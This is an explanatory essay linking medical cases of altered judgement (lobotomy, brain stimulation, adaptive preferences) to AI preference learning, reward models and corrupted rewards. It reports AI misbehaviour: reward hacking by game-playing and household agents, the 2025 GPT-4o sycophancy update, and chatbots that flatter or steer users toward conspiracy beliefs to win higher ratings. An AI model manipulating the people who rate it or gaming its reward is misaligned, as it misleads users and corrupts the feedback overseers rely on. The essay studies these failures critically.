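People who dismiss disabled people's reports of being happy often say that those people have merely adapted. Marsh replies that everyone adapts, so the doubters should be just as suspicious of their own contentment. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, whose work Marsh discusses, would still let us discount the word of kidnap victims who come to prefer having been kidnapped, if we have independent reasons to think their psychological condition makes them unreliable.

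The disputes over ECT and psychiatric drugs called for the same standard. Cutting the connections to the frontal lobes gives us a reason to think that someone can't judge their own life, while a broken spine does not. That reason is much stronger if the family has watched the patient stop caring about them.

### Adaptive preferences

People may also stop wanting something because they can't have it. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences formed in this way *adaptive preferences*. His essay *Sour grapes* uses them to argue against utilitarianism. If welfare is just getting what you want, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them.

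According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster understood adaptive preferences as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting the unattainable. A Stoic or Buddhist who deliberately cultivates desires that fit the world is acting more rationally, as the preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* points out.

Giving people back a missing option should weaken an adaptive preference but do little to repair a damaged capacity to care. The fox who calls grapes sour because he can't reach them has an unreliable opinion but a working sense of taste, so giving him a grape would test the opinion. Similarly, a wheelchair user in a city whose buses have no ramps may say she has no interest in travelling. If she has adapted to the lack of ramps, she may change her mind when the city fits them. But a lobotomy patient who has lost interest in her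 friends may remain indifferent even if they come to dinner every week.

Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, separates adaptive preferences that are a poor guide to the person's own interests from those that are a poor guide only to policy. A wheelchair user may be right that she is content at home, but the city would still be wrong to treat her contentment as a reason not to fit ramps. Similarly, a hospital shouldn't stop offering rehabilitation because its long-stay patients say they are happy where they are, even if that is true.

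### Telling learning from corruption

To tell whether a person whose judgement has changed has learned something, it is more useful to look at what they can do afterwards than at whether the change was deliberate. Most people who come to like olives never planned to. An antidepressant that relieves someone of the false belief that they are worthless works by a process they can't observe, but it leaves them a better judge.

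One test is whether patients can say how a treatment has harmed them, since someone who can't say this can't have weighed the harm. "Janet", who had deep brain stimulation for OCD, passes because she said she could no longer concentrate on a magazine and cared less about other people. Rylander's patients fail. But a person can name a loss without feeling it, as when a man says he used to worry about his daughter in the same tone he would use to say he used to take sugar in his tea. A mother who has forgotten her labour also fails the test, although she can still judge the rest of her care.

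A more demanding test is whether the person still responds to reasons and to other good things in life. The woman with the thalamic electrode understood what it was doing to her and begged her family to limit her access to it, but her knowledge no longer governed what she did. Patients in the SALOME trial praised their treatment because it had helped them get housing or see their families again, and some left treatment when it didn't suit them.

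This criterion needs a comparison with how the person was before, since severe depression also makes people indifferent to most things. It also shouldn't count every fixed commitment as damage. No argument would persuade most parents to give up a child to get back their old free time, but they still listen to reasons about money, work and schools.

Another criterion is whether the person would decide the same way once the effect has ended. If a patient approves of stimulation both while it is on and while it is off, neither state on its own explains the approval. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because someone whose depression has come back may dismiss a good year as an illusion, and the former colostomy patients had no brain damage to explain their low ratings. The criterion can't be applied to lobotomy, because the effect is permanent.

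Accuracy is probably the best criterion where it applies, because learning should make people better at something that others can check. A trained wine taster can tell apart two wines that seem identical to a novice, which is a reason to respect the taster's view of which is better. People on Adderall felt they had done better on tests when overall they had not. If the economics course taught its students something, they should make fewer mistakes of the kind they would have recognised even before taking it, such as sitting through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket. But accuracy can't settle whether it is good to be more selfish, and a treatment could improve someone's reasoning while weakening their affections.

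### Practical tests

Patients can say before treatment what would count as success, so that they can't lower the standard afterwards. This worked fairly well for patients who were asked before deep brain stimulation which characteristics they most feared losing. Altered judgement could still have affected their later answers, but not which characteristics they were asked about.

Judgements made in advance are unreliable when people don't understand what they are judging. Most of the emergency staff in Gill's comparison would have judged beforehand that life after paralysis was poor, and most paralysed people would have disagreed. Patients can more safely decide in advance what doctors should measure, such as days at work or visits to friends, than whether the resulting life will be worth living. Doctors should also allow for benefits that nobody thought to list.

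Informants are most reliable when they report what they have seen. The wife of the man with the pelvic tumour could see that he was restless with pain, whereas Bert Langer's father could only guess that his son was free of torment. Doctors can get better accounts by asking relatives about particular incidents and by interviewing them both before and after treatment.

Asking the patient to judge the treatment while it is off worked for the Dutch man who chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, because he knew both states and could reason well without stimulation. The method fails when being off the treatment also distorts judgement, as it did for the regular users of sleeping pills, who judged their sleep less accurately without the drug. Before relying on a judgement made off treatment, a doctor has to check whether withdrawal or the illness itself is distorting it. It also helps to ask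 the patient both on and off treatment and to take seriously any agreement between the two answers.

Matched or randomised controls show what would have happened without the treatment, which neither patients nor relatives can observe. Robin's pairs are the best example, because they corrected the impression from Freeman's figures that lobotomy helped patients leave hospital. Badly chosen controls mislead, as the conflicting comparisons from West Virginia showed.

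Randomisation solves the problem of choosing controls, but it doesn't make the patients' reports reliable, as the Adderall trial showed. Paul and Healy go further, arguing that if a treatment replaces people's core preferences, the untreated group is no longer a proper comparison for the treated one. That is a serious problem for a trial that measures satisfaction, but much less so for one that counts who is in hospital, because the count doesn't depend on what patients prefer. A trial of a treatment that might alter judgement therefore needs at least one outcome that doesn't depend on that judgement.

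Randomised withdrawal is useful for people who have been on a treatment for years. Researchers randomly choose some of them to stop and others to continue. Curran's trial of older people on sleeping pills used a version of this method, and its results suggest that the pills were no longer helping the people who volunteered to stop very much.

The same method can exaggerate a drug's benefit if people stop suddenly or the trial ends too soon. In the earlier opioid example, the body's opposing process adds 2 points of pain, so a trial lasting only a few days would show a benefit of 3 points when the lasting benefit is 1. Withdrawal may have inflated the results of Leucht's pooled antipsychotic trials in the same way. The method also requires a treatment that can be stopped, so it can be used with an electrode, which can be switched off, but not with surgery that permanently disconnects a frontal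 lobe.

Researchers can also test the faculty at risk directly, as Cohen and Kaplan's team did when they measured initiative after cingulotomy. A direct test fails if it measures the wrong thing. The usual memory tests after ECT, for example, checked new learning instead of personal memories. Researchers need to test patients before treatment too, or they can't tell damage from a lifelong trait.

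Testing a patient's concern directly, before and after treatment, helps a doctor judge how strongly the patient's praise suggests that the treatment helped. Suppose that 90% of the patients a treatment helps would praise it. If the treatment also makes people indifferent, perhaps 80% of those it doesn't help would praise it too. Praise then multiplies the odds that it helped by 90/80, or about 1.1, so a doctor who put the chance at 50% beforehand should now put it at 53%. Among patients whose tests show that their concern is intact, perhaps only 30% of those it didn't help would praise it. Praise would then triple the odds, raising the chance from 50% to 75%.

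## AI systems that learn preferences from altered people

Companies that train chatbots rely on users to judge the answers, much as doctors rely on patients to judge a treatment. *Preference learning* means training an AI system to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. If an answer gets a high rating by making the user a worse judge, the system will learn to give more answers like it.

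### How a reward model learns from choices

In the usual method, people see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a function that scores an answer by how much it predicts people will approve. The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, and exp(*x*) means the number *e* raised to the power *x*, then:

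probability that someone picks A = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The engineers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that companies now also train on material generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central part. Most of that feedback records what people liked at the time rather than what served them later.

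Suppose 73 out of 100 people prefer a flattering review of their short story to an accurate one. A reward model trained on their choices will score flattery one point higher, whether the praise gave them the courage to keep writing or left them unable to see what was wrong with the story. In the formula from the first section, the choices are *R*, which the reward model learns to predict. Like a doctor who has only the patient's word, it has no independent measure of *W*, how people are actually doing.

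### Ten volunteers who all say yes

The difficulty is greatest in judging a new state of mind. Suppose someone invents a physically safe procedure that puts people into permanent bliss, and an AI system must advise whether to offer it to everyone. The AI is cautious at first. Then ten volunteers try the procedure, and all of them say that it is wonderful and that everyone should have it.

Suppose the AI starts with these estimates:

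| Possibility | Chance beforehand | Chance that a volunteer endorses the state |
|---|---|---|
| The state is good | 10% | 95% |
| The state is bad, but alters people's judgement so that they approve of it | 30% | 95% |
| The state is bad, and people in it can tell | 60% | 5% |

A simple learner overlooks the second possibility and assumes that people in a bad state can always tell, so it assigns the whole 90% to that case. Its odds that the state is good start at 1 to 9, and each endorsement multiplies them by 19, because an endorsement is 19 times as likely if the state is good (95% against 5%). A careful learner considers all three possibilities.

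| Volunteers, all in favour | Chance that the state is good, simple learner | Chance that the state is good, careful learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 68% | 23% |
| 2 | 98% | 24.9% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 25% |

After ten volunteers, the simple learner puts the chance of being wrong at about one in 680 billion. The careful learner can almost rule out the possibility that the state is bad and people can tell after the first two endorsements, but it learns nothing from later ones. The two remaining possibilities predict endorsement equally well, so they stay in their original ratio of 10 to 30, and the chance that the state is good stays at 25% even if a million more volunteers agree.

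If the chance of a good outcome is 25%, the AI should advise against bliss for everyone unless the benefit of a good outcome would be more than three times the harm of a bad one. This calculation leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence, which matters because the procedure is permanent.

The exact ceiling depends on the two endorsement rates being equal, which nobody could know. Suppose 99% of people endorse a state that corrupts their judgement, while 95% endorse a good one, because a few people dislike almost anything. Ten endorsements out of ten would then lower the chance that the state is good to 18%. A hundred out of a hundred would lower it to about 0.5%, because we would expect around five complaints about a good state. If only 90% endorsed the corrupting state, ten endorsements out of ten would raise the chance to 36%. Testing many volunteers can therefore raise or lower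 the chance that the state is good, depending on small differences between two rates that the AI has guessed.

The careful learner still gives the endorsements some weight, and its ceiling depends on how plausible the second possibility was to begin with. Otherwise, a defender of the volunteers could object that the method lets anyone discount any testimony, which was a fault of Breggin's theory of spellbinding. For a new mattress, the chance that it is bad but corrupts the sleeper's judgement might be 0.1%. With a 10% chance that the mattress is good, the ceiling would be 10 out of 10.1, or 99%. The 30% for bliss is high because a procedure that makes people permanently happy must act on the same feelings they would use to notice that something was wrong.

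Some of that 30% may also reflect a disagreement about ethics. If a life is good exactly to the extent that it feels good, people in lasting bliss are right to endorse it, and the second possibility becomes very unlikely. That possibility depends on a further claim, such as that it is bad for a father to stop caring whether his children are well. An AI that is unsure about this ethical question can't settle it by testing the volunteers.

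Reward models normally pool everyone's choices, which creates a further problem as the procedure spreads. Suppose ordinary people would choose bliss over their present life 20% of the time, and people already in bliss would choose it 95% of the time. Once people in bliss make up more than 40% of those giving feedback, most of the pooled choices will favour bliss and the reward model will score it above ordinary life, even if no one else has changed their mind.

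### Evidence that would move the estimate

The careful learner needs evidence that is more likely if the state is good than if it only corrupts judgement. One source is verdicts from outside the state, such as those of volunteers who try a temporary version and give their opinion some weeks after it ends. If 80% of them would still endorse a good state, but only 20% would endorse one that had corrupted their judgement, each favourable verdict multiplies the odds that the state is good by four. Starting from a 25% chance that the state is good, one favourable verdict would raise it to 57%, two to 84% and three to 96%.

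That calculation assumes that the former volunteers' judgments are independent, which is optimistic. If leaving bliss makes people crave it, as happened to the woman who kept demanding the control for her thalamic electrode, they may all endorse it for that reason. They may also all overrate it if ordinary life seems dull for a month afterwards. A week of bliss may also be a poor guide to forty years of it.

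Researchers could also get evidence by testing the volunteers' faculties. They could check whether people in bliss still notice a child's distress, remember what they used to care about and can name something they have lost through the procedure. If volunteers would pass such tests 90% of the time in a good state and 30% of the time in a corrupting one, a pass would triple the odds that the state is good, raising the chance from 25% to 50%. Testing a thousand more people would not raise it much further, because researchers would become surer that the state spares the faculties they tested but would learn nothing about any they had not thought to include.

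### Corrupted reward

Computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In its model, each situation, or "state", has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the system sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function may have changed. The observed reward corresponds to the patient's report, and the true reward to the patient's welfare. In one hypothetical example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In a real example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

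"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that, without limits on how the reward can be corrupted, no method of learning does well in the worst case. The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. Where the true reward is 0.9 in one world, it is 0.1 in the other, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are identical. The robot therefore has exactly as much evidence that the reward for showering is false and the reward for baking cakes is real as it has for the reverse. Because the system can't tell which world it is in, it behaves the same way in both, and its gains in one are offset by losses in the other. Its worst-case *regret*, meaning the true reward it misses compared with a system that knew the truth, is therefore at least half the greatest regret possible.

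Everitt and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since a signal that may be corrupt in any way has no fixed connection to the truth. Real corruption is more limited, so they made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, the system can never get trapped, and good states are plentiful. Even then, a system that knew its rewards might be corrupt and tried to work out the true ones could do almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, its average loss could reach 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Knowing that corruption existed didn't help, because nothing the system observed showed where it was. The careful learner at 25% is in a similar position. It avoids false certainty, but it can't find out which of the two possibilities is true.

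In these cases, the system learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against a corrupt state that exaggerates its own reward. Everitt and colleagues showed that learning becomes possible again if information about each state can also come from elsewhere. One trustworthy vantage point is enough. Without one, if at most *q* vantage points are corrupt, the system needs more than 2*q* of them and can accept the majority result. For example, if one is corrupt, it needs three, because the two uncorrupted ones will agree. They listed three ways to get this information: watching what a human supervisor chooses to do, learning values from stories, and occasionally asking people for a careful evaluation. They judged stories and careful evaluations the safest.

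All ten volunteers are speaking from within bliss, so they don't provide ten separate vantage points. Friends who have stayed out, or volunteers who have come back, would add new ones. But the theorem requires most vantage points to be accurate, and outsiders can be wrong too, as the emergency staff apparently were about paralysis. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors by a human judge, as opposed to a faulty sensor, probably need different assumptions.

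They also suggested that the system pick at random from the options that look good instead of searching for the very best one. This works if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Such a system would seldom choose permanent bliss, or any other single state whose reported reward was far above the rest.

### Rewards that change

Everitt and colleagues assumed that there is a true reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person has a different reward function in each state of mind, the AI can affect which state the person is in, and none of the reward functions is defined as the correct one.

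The main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Before he is converted, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Afterwards, he rates each further day of them at +100. An AI that adds up the ratings Bob gives each day loses 100 on the first day, breaks even on the second and is ahead from the third, so over any period of three days or more its best plan is to convert him. The AI can arrive at this plan just by looking for the highest total, without any wish to deceive Bob.

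Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement an AI should serve, and found a cost in each.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Ignores all earlier objections, so any change that ends in approval succeeds |
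| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early mistakes, and can still lead people into lives they hate |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people to improve on that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they would have changed | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
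| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still push people away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every one the person could come to have, all of which must like the result at least as well as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

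Relying on the initial judgement can fail, even though it predates the treatment and so seems the natural protection against a corrupted judgement. Carroll and colleagues show how with an example adapted from Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI that serves his original wish will push him to become a poet and keep him at it while he begs to stop. And if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the AI, it will work to keep him one.

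In the bliss case, an AI that added up ratings as they came in, or asked people at the end, would probably give everyone the procedure. The last notion in the table would forbid this as long as people's present judgement opposed it. It would still allow the relief from compulsions that deep brain stimulation gave "Adrian", because he wanted that relief both before and after the treatment.

The same numbers can also describe a good change if the example is not conspiracy theories but a treatment that a severely depressed man refuses and is later glad to have had. Most people will side with his later judgement. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine which judgement deserves authority. As in the medical cases, we also need to know how the change came about and what it did to the person.

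Carroll and colleagues use deliberately small examples, which prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without first settling the theory.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots resembles the second notion in the table. People rate an answer after reading it, so it has already affected them by the time they judge it. A chatbot can therefore raise its score by improving the answer or by influencing the rater, for example through flattery. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree with users *sycophancy*.

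OpenAI ran into this problem on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, stoking their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

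Before the release, OpenAI had compared the versions on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the users' favourable ratings against the testers' vague unease, and it went with the ratings. The testers were a little like the relatives of a lobotomy patient, because they were watching the behaviour and not just enjoying it.

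In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers that people enjoy today and regret next week, but not with changes they never come to regret, as with Freeman's correspondents, who were still thanking him years later.

### Do people prefer the answers that mislead them?

Several experiments have since measured how people rate flattering chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was willing to disagree. Afterwards, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were 25% surer that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it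 again.

Here the chatbot affected the standard by which people judged it. Somebody who now believes that a quarrel was entirely his sister's fault will naturally think that a chatbot that said so gave good advice. We can't conclude from this experiment that these people were wrong, because nobody heard the other person's side. But in a companion experiment, 804 people read invented disputes based on online posts in which readers had blamed the writer. The sycophantic answer raised people's belief that the writer was in the right by 62%, and they again rated it 9% higher.

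People may also enjoy agreement without any change in their judgement. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. They seem to have distinguished between feeling understood and getting useful advice, but a company that recorded only their choice would not see that distinction.

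*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies that ranged from critical to gushing. People could tell the levels apart, and they rated neutral or mildly supportive replies higher than critical ones, but their ratings fell as the flattery grew stronger. Gushing replies regained some perceived warmth in conversations about personal relationship conflicts. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), however, people felt less respected by a chatbot designed to be objective than by an ordinary one or either of two sycophantic ones.

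Sharma and colleagues used software to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They were looking for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

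They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs, such as that the police were coordinating surveillance of them, also scored above average. But users gave lower ratings than average when they had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them and then felt that "it wasn't me".

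This difference in ratings resembles the contrast between the silence of lobotomy patients and the complaints of ECT patients, but the method may have produced much of it. The software identified a false belief partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user makes, and identified the regretted messages partly from expressions of regret. We would expect good ratings from the first group and bad ratings from the second in any case. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better answer.

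Random assignment avoids this problem. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the theory with some people and against it with others, and it moved beliefs substantially in both directions. Compared with people who heard the case against the theory, those who heard the case for it rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. The ratings may differ because promoting a conspiracy theory makes for a livelier conversation than debunking one, but a system trained on them would still have learned to promote conspiracies.

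Unlike the lasting effects of surgery, the chatbot's effect on belief reversed when the researchers later corrected what it had said. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it far less effective at spreading the theories.

A reward model does not necessarily reproduce the bias in users' ratings either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations designed to invite harmful answers, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from larger batches, which favours the replies the reward model scores highest, did not much change the share of harmful replies. The software that graded the replies was unreliable, so it could have missed a modest effect. Together with OpenAI's experience, this suggests that training on raw thumbs-up ratings is more dangerous than training on a reward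 model built for other aims, though this one did not noticeably reduce harmful replies.

### How far can a chatbot change someone?

The best test so far suggests that chatbots can't easily change people without their noticing, at least in politics, which makes it less urgent to worry about AI systems learning preferences from people they have altered. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard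 deviations, or 21 points.

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of two months of covert argument, presumably in part because few people spend much time chatting about economic policy. This fits earlier results from conversations that people had agreed to have. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

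Advice without a persuasive aim may have even less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung et al., 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody before deciding. They considered the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ across conditions, so people can evidently think highly of an adviser whose advice did not change their decision.

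Velez and colleagues measured an opinion, which can change without impairing the faculties a person used to form it. Their result is therefore reassuring about covert persuasion on one policy, but less reassuring about a companion that someone consults every evening about their marriage. Personal subjects come up far more often in conversations with a companion, and Sharma and colleagues found that the risks were concentrated in those subjects.

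### How far the medical precedent applies

Most of the harm in these studies is milder than evaluator corruption in the medical cases. A man whom a chatbot has falsely persuaded that he won an argument can still be talked out of that belief, but persuasion can't make a patient care again after his frontal lobes have been disconnected. The medical cases are a closer precedent when the AI impairs a person's ability to judge, as might happen if someone stopped checking anything the chatbot told them, and they would be an almost exact precedent for permanent bliss.

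With both lobotomy and AI systems, the people affected can be sincerely satisfied, the first warning may come from somebody who has not been affected, and short-term approval is the easiest evidence to collect. But lobotomists had to decide to operate, whereas a system trained on approval can drift towards altering its users without anybody deciding that it should, because users overrate answers that make them less critical. One user's approval also helps to shape the answers that everyone else receives, while a contented lobotomy patient might have influenced one hospital.

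AI also makes it easier to run the tests that the clinics of the 1940s neglected. A company can randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot before the general release. Velez and colleagues had a comparison group, a fixed period of eight weeks and a preregistered analysis plan, all of which were rare in psychiatry in Freeman's day. Sharma and colleagues also recommend randomised trials, along with interviews and records of the same user across many conversations.

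An AI could propose a temporary version of bliss and randomly assign half of the volunteers to wait for it. Beforehand, each volunteer would name the people and projects they cared about most, and researchers would test how the volunteer responded to bad news about those people and projects. Interviewers who did not know which volunteers had been in bliss would question the volunteers' relatives before and after. The volunteers would judge bliss once while in it and again some months after leaving it.

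The AI should not have sole charge of such a trial. If it already learns from people it has altered, it may choose measures on which they do well, and may do so in good faith, as Bailey did at Chelmsford if Ellard was right about him. People who have not had the procedure should therefore choose the measures and hold the results. They should also keep feedback from people in bliss separate from everyone else's, so that a reward model doesn't count each new recruit's approval as further support for the procedure.
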